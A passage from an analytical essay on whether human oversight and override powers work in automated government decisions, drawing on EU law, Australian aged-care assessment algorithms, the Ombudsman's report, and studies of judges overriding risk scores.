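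The raters were bystanders rather than the people who had described their troubles. They saw single written replies, which favours a system that doesn't tire and can write three careful paragraphs in seconds. A crisis worker's skill may lie more in what she does over an hour, including when she stays silent. Still, the result is evidence against the view, held by many people when Weizenbaum was writing, that a being without feeling would be recognisably cold. It is consistent with Véliz's view that a moral zombie would behave just as a caring person would.

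A compassionate reply also differs from a good decision because the model gives up nothing by writing it and does not have to choose between the person it comforts and someone else with an equal claim. *AI and the Law* describes experiments on contracts in which one party had fallen into hardship. Human participants sometimes gave up their rights and even shared the other party's losses. GPT-4o almost never shared the losses, and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right. Katz calls this an "empathy gap". Some people would see strict enforcement as keeping promises, and a trader who depends on prompt payment might prefer the model's answer. But a system that can write a moving letter to a bankrupt customer may also advise his creditor to collect the full debt.

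An asylum office could have its refusals written by a system not known to feel. An applicant who had spoken in a flat voice would get a letter telling him to leave the country, but also acknowledging how painful it must have been to describe his arrest and thanking him for his courage. Bystanders might rate that letter as more compassionate than two stiff lines from a tired official granting another man's claim.

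## What a human in the loop contributes in practice

Most laws on automated decisions would let a computer write that letter, as long as an official had considered the man's claim. Legislators who don't want to leave such decisions to machines usually require a *human in the loop*, a person who must take part in or approve a decision that a machine prepares. Many also give that person an *override*, the power to replace the machine's result with her own. This arrangement appeals to nearly everybody because the official can feel and care and the machine can be consistent, but it works in practice only if something the official understands about the applicant can still change the result.

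### What the law asks of the human

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions apply, for example, when the person has consented or a national law permits the decision. Someone who has consented can still insist that a human step in, and can contest the result. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that a company cannot avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when refusing a loan. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

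Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. High-risk systems include many that help judges apply the law, help officials examine asylum claims or assess who is eligible for public benefits. Under a non-binding recital, AI may support judges, but the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". The Article 14 duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for courts, asylum and benefits, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (2026).

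Australian judges have considered whether a decision exists if nobody thought about it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer typed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter telling Mr Pintarich that he could settle his debt for about A$839,000, interest included. He paid, but the tax office then said that it had never agreed to cancel the rest of the interest, and two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court accepted this. They held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the law's idea of a decision must change as machines make more of them, and that an agency should not be able to disown its letter because nobody had thought about its contents.

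The mental process that the majority required protected the tax office and cost the taxpayer a great deal of money. An officer could have met the requirement by thinking about the interest for a minute. None of these rules requires anyone to understand suffering. Article 14 requires the overseer to understand the machine, and a judge could do that perfectly with no idea what the mother's imprisonment would do to her six-year-old son.

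### The home-care algorithm that assessors cannot overrule

Australia's home-care system uses human assessors but gives them no say over how much help a person gets. The Support at Home programme pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and physiotherapy. A trained assessor interviews the older person, which can take up to three hours in complicated cases, and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. Since 1 November 2025, one algorithm has assigned the person to one of eight funding levels, and another has set their priority in the queue. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the classification algorithm rules-based, and the government insists that it is not artificial intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, the levels run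 from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. A mistake of one level can cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, describes how the calculation works. The algorithm first takes into account what the person can do for herself, then how well her needs are already being met, and finally "compounding factors", which make her care more complicated than that of other people with similar abilities. An assessor who plans to recommend continuing help at home must accept the level the algorithm produces.

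The assessor can override the algorithm to recommend some short-term programmes or a place in a care home. Oddly, if the algorithm put someone like the 84-year-old woman with dementia on level 4 and the assessor thought she needed level 5 to be safe in her own house, the assessor could not recommend level 5 but could recommend that she move into a care home.

At a Senate hearing reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, Senator David Pocock asked what the point was of having a person make the decision if that person could not change it. He was asking about the assessment delegate, a second official who checks the assessment and formally approves the result. Julia Atkinson, a senior official in the department, answered that delegates were "a point of check and balance" because they made sure assessors had filled in the questionnaire properly. She said the assessor's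 decision was to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately represented the person the assessor had just met.

That may well be enough of a mental process to satisfy the *Pintarich* majority, but it is a decision about the answers, not about what the old woman needs. Assessors can also write comments in their own words, which they said in trials that they valued, but the algorithm does not use these comments. If an assessor wrote that the woman sits in her kitchen in the evenings and asks to go home, the remark would not affect her funding. It could still help the assessor draw up a support plan, which sets out how to use the money. So the assessor's understanding can influence whether someone visits in the evening or the morning, but not how many visits the woman can afford.

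### The case for consistency

The government had a serious reason for limiting assessors' discretion. Greg Pugh, another senior official, told the hearing that under the old system people with similar needs had received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved 20 to 25 per cent of home-care packages at the highest of the four old levels, but as many as 60 per cent in some parts of the country. He said that some people received more than they needed and that unspent funds in the old programme reached A$4 billion.

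This is a milder version of the asylum lottery. Assessors very likely caused some of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, because some regions may have had frailer residents. In its papers, the department promises that people with similar characteristics and needs will get the same funding. An old man with a strict assessor would have reason to welcome that.

But an algorithm can give everyone with the same answers the same wrong level of support. To check whether the levels are right, researchers would have to see whether people who received the recommended help did well with it. The Hindustan Times article says that nobody has published evidence of such a check. Instead, experts looked at people's answers and estimated how much support those people would need, and experts often disagree. The questionnaire also combines eleven clinical tests, each with its own errors.

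The department collected its main data in a live trial of 22,002 assessments in 2023. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the data, found that assessors hardly used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Assessors gave the depression questionnaire to fewer than 3 per cent of people, probably because few met the criteria for it. The consultants judged whether the data could support a classification system that worked alongside human funding decisions. Their remit did not include judging whether the system would be good enough to replace the human.

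### How the override disappeared

Accounts differ on when the government removed the override. The Medical Republic reports that the Senate hearing was told the government had decided to do so before the 2024–25 budget in May 2024. But guidance from May 2025 still allowed assessors to adjust the result, according to HelloCare (2025), and the software had override buttons. In late October 2025, days before the new system began, the department told assessment organisations that a new edition of their manual had "clarified" when they could use those buttons. Either the government changed its mind late, or it had decided early and the people writing the guidance did not know.

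Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that people have made 989 requests for a review of their results since November, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous financial year. By early June 2026 the department had dealt with 606 of them. It upheld 92 results and changed or set aside 132, which is about 59 per cent of those 224. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The 59 per cent is not the algorithm's error rate, because people ask for a review when they think something has gone wrong, and a reviewer may have corrected an answer in the questionnaire without disagreeing with the calculation.

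The government then gradually restored some human influence. In early June it announced a faster route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to reflect how urgent their cases were. From 29 June, delegates could send an assessment back to the assessor, who could correct the answers and run the algorithm again. In The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, Professor Kathy Eagar, a prominent critic of the tool, calls this a workaround that lets the department avoid admitting a problem. By July there was also a procedure for referring complicated cases to the department. As Liao points out, the algorithm's output still determined the final funding.

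In October the department published more about how the classification works. Ten days later the government announced another route for reviewing exceptional cases, which it expects to open in January 2027.

### The Ombudsman's report

On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a 104-page report finding that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he called the tool a "technological black box" because the public could not tell how answers led to results. A year earlier, an official in the department had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model", because outside experts could examine it. The official also conceded that the rules did not state the equations for the compounding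 factors. The Ombudsman welcomed the October publication but could not yet say whether experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

The department defended itself by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 later assessments, which it had used to improve the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier laws. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that he also found the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. This complicates the case for giving assessors more power, though the missing checks are easier to fix than the law.

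He criticised the government's main argument. In a statement quoted by Orange City Life, he said that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". He added that the department "did not, and may still not, understand" important parts of the legal framework it had created.

The most important of his ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. He also wanted clearer explanations of how to appeal, stronger audits and a full review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm. The department merely "noted" the recommendation on overrides and pointed to its narrower procedure for complicated cases. The government had already commissioned an independent review, due in the first half of 2027. Opposition senator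 Anne Ruston had introduced a bill to restore the override, and in November a Senate committee urged changing the law immediately, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC news story.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or how often it gave people the wrong level. Social Mag (2026) describes one complaint in the report, from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease. The system assigned her a wait of ten or eleven months although her needs were considerable. We cannot infer from this one case how many others there are.

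It also doesn't show whether assessors would correct more mistakes than they introduced. Suppose that the algorithm puts 85 of every 100 people on the right level, and that assessors override it for 20 of the 100, always choosing the right level when the algorithm was wrong. If it was wrong about 12 of those 20, the number of correct results rises to 89. If it was wrong about only 8, the number falls to 81. The result depends on which cases the assessors override, and researchers have measured this in other fields.

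### Discretion that nobody uses

People may also have the power to depart from a computer's result and never use it. Australian job seekers can lose their benefits if they fail to do certain activities. In 2022 parliament gave officials discretion over whether a failure should lead to cancellation. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that nobody built this step into the computer system, which went on cancelling payments automatically, and that officials did not consider the question either. Nobody noticed the error for almost a year and a half, until outside lawyers advising on something else pointed it out. The department took almost ten more months to stop the cancellations.

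These officials had more legal authority than the home-care assessors, but this did not help the job seekers. An official who knew that one man had missed an appointment because his daughter was in hospital could have spared him, but nothing in her working day prompted her to consider whether she should.

In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, although legislators often assume that a person who may override a computer will do so when it matters. The policies can also make it easier for a government to adopt a bad algorithm, because it can point to the official who is supposed to catch the errors and blame her when she does not. Green would require agencies to show evidence that the oversight works before they use the system,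 and then to seek public approval.

In "Humans in the Loop" (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that legislators also tend to leave unclear what the human is for. They list nine roles, including correcting errors, taking over when the system fails, treating people with dignity, accepting the blame and slowing things down. The same official may not be able to do all of these. If an office judges her by how many cases she finishes, for example, she will be bad at slowing things down. The Australian assessor mainly does what they call interface work, helping people to use the system, although the public may believe she is there to correct it.

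Psychologists call excessive reliance on a computer's advice *automation bias*. In an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999), people did a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid often missed problems it failed to flag, while those without it noticed nearly all of them. But people may rely just as much on human advice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave Dutch participants, including civil servants, advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and did not find that people followed the algorithm more. An official who signs whatever the computer recommends might also sign whatever a senior colleague recommends. If so, replacing the computer with the colleague would not make her think harder.

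### Judges who override

Judges defer less than this suggests. In "Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" (2023), the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They compared the judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have done, using differences in leniency between judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. When overriding the algorithm, ten per cent of the judges did better than it, while the rest did worse, and most of these did no better than if they had overridden recommendations at random.

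Those few judges seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm did not have, and to have reacted less to striking events. Perhaps one of them learned in court that a defendant's sister had agreed to drive him to his next hearing. A less successful judge may have been thinking about a man he had released the month before who then committed a notorious crime. Both would probably say they were looking at the individual and not just at a score. The study supports keeping an override for judges who use it well, though a court would first have to identify those judges.

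It also measured success only by whether judges could tell who would misbehave before trial. Sentencing has other aims. Virginia gives its judges a risk score for many people convicted of non-violent crimes, so that they can keep those unlikely to reoffend out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the results in "Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans", first circulated in 2019. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

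One reason judges overrode the risk score was age. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the score, but judges continued to treat young defendants leniently. Judges have long thought that a nineteen-year-old deserves less blame than a forty-year-old for the same act, and a risk score does not measure blame. Their overrides look like mistakes when assessed only as predictions of crime. Out of concern for her son, a judge might not imprison the mother who carried drugs, and a researcher who counted only reoffending might likewise see that as a mistake. Some overrides, though, may come from a dislike of being told what to do rather than from mercy.

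The two studies therefore lead to different advice. Where everyone agrees on a single aim and can measure it, as with preventing defendants from absconding before trial, most judges should probably override the machine less often. But if the machine measures only one of several aims, a judge who always followed it would be abandoning the others. Legislators could also limit how far a judge may depart from the machine's result, as in the economists' model of limited discretion. For example, they could allow Australian assessors to move someone up or down by only one level.

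### Summaries of asylum interviews

An official can be free to decide a claim and still see the applicant only through a machine's output. The UK Home Office's "Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process" (2025) describes two trials. In one, a language model summarised asylum interview transcripts, and officials used the summaries when deciding claims. The other trial tested a tool that answered questions about conditions in applicants' countries. The summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case. Fewer than half of the officials who tried the summary tool said it gave them the correct information, and the Home Office removed 9 per cent of the summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript.

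No machine decided anybody's claim, so a rule against solely automated decisions would not help an applicant who thought his summary was misleading. The EU's AI Act might not help much either, since it exempts some systems that only do preparatory tasks. A government could argue that summarising is preparatory, although the summary may determine what the official believes happened.

Suppose the man with the flat voice again leaves out his second night in the police station. When the interviewer returns to it, he is silent for some time, then says a few words. An accurate summary of the transcript might state that the police detained and assaulted him over two nights. This may help him, because it doesn't mention the gap, which an official in a hurry might take for a lie. Another summary, also accurate, might report that he "initially omitted" the second night, which could lose him the case.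 Neither summary shows the official how the interviewer put the question or what the man was talking about when he stopped.

A tired official who reads a long transcript at five o'clock may also miss the second night. If she used the 23 minutes to go back to the difficult passages, she might understand the man better than before. But if her manager raises the number of claims she has to decide each week, she will have no chance to check the original and find errors in the summary. In the trial, somebody identified the faulty summaries and removed them. In ordinary use, finding them would mean comparing summaries with transcripts, which takes up some of the time the summaries are supposed to save.

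### When an official's understanding can affect the decision

To understand a particular person, an official needs some contact with him, or at least with his own words. Contact exposes her to his flat voice and to any prejudice she has about flat voices, so a transcript might be fairer to him. But contact also lets her learn things the form did not ask about. About a quarter of the Australian assessments take place by telephone. If an assessor asks the old woman over the telephone whether she manages to cook, the woman will probably say yes. An assessor who visited might smell gas in the kitchen. Even then, a morning visit would not show what happens in the evenings, so the assessor should also talk to the daughter.

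What the assessor learns can help the old woman only if it reaches somebody with authority to change the result. The Ombudsman recommended giving that authority to delegates, whereas Senator Ruston's bill, as Liao describes it, would give it to assessors. Because the assessor is the one who meets the older person, delegates given this power would need to read the comments that the algorithm ignores or telephone the assessor.

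Letting assessors correct the answers and rerun the algorithm is a poor substitute. An assessor who is sure that level 4 is too low, but can change only the answers, has a reason to record that the woman walks a little worse than she does. The American jurors who acquitted murderers did something similar. If many assessors distorted their answers this way, the department would also be using false information whenever it tried to improve the algorithm.

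Officials also need time, which long queues make scarce. An official with forty files to decide in one afternoon will follow the recommendation, even if the law allows her to depart from it. In October 2025 about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged-care assessment, according to the Australian National Audit Office, and the average wait was 53.5 days. Longer interviews make everyone else in the queue wait longer, so a government cannot simply let assessors take as much time as they like. It can hire more assessors, or reserve long interviews for people whose answers leave the most doubt.

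Finally, the official should have to give reasons, so that someone else can tell a useful override from a prejudice. Rules often require reasons only for overrides. Australian assessors who press the override button must enter a reason, and the department monitors how often they use it, but it does not ask them to explain why they accepted a result. This makes agreeing with the machine less work than disagreeing. An official should have to explain either decision, at least when the applicant has raised something the machine did not consider.

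An official's written reasons may be incomplete, like those of the judges in the war-crimes experiment who never mentioned the defendant's character, and she may copy them from her last decision. But a reviewer can still examine them. If she writes that she disbelieved a man because he did not mention the second night until the interviewer asked again, his lawyer can answer with a doctor's report on how torture victims remember. If she writes only that she agrees with the summary, the lawyer can't tell which point to answer.
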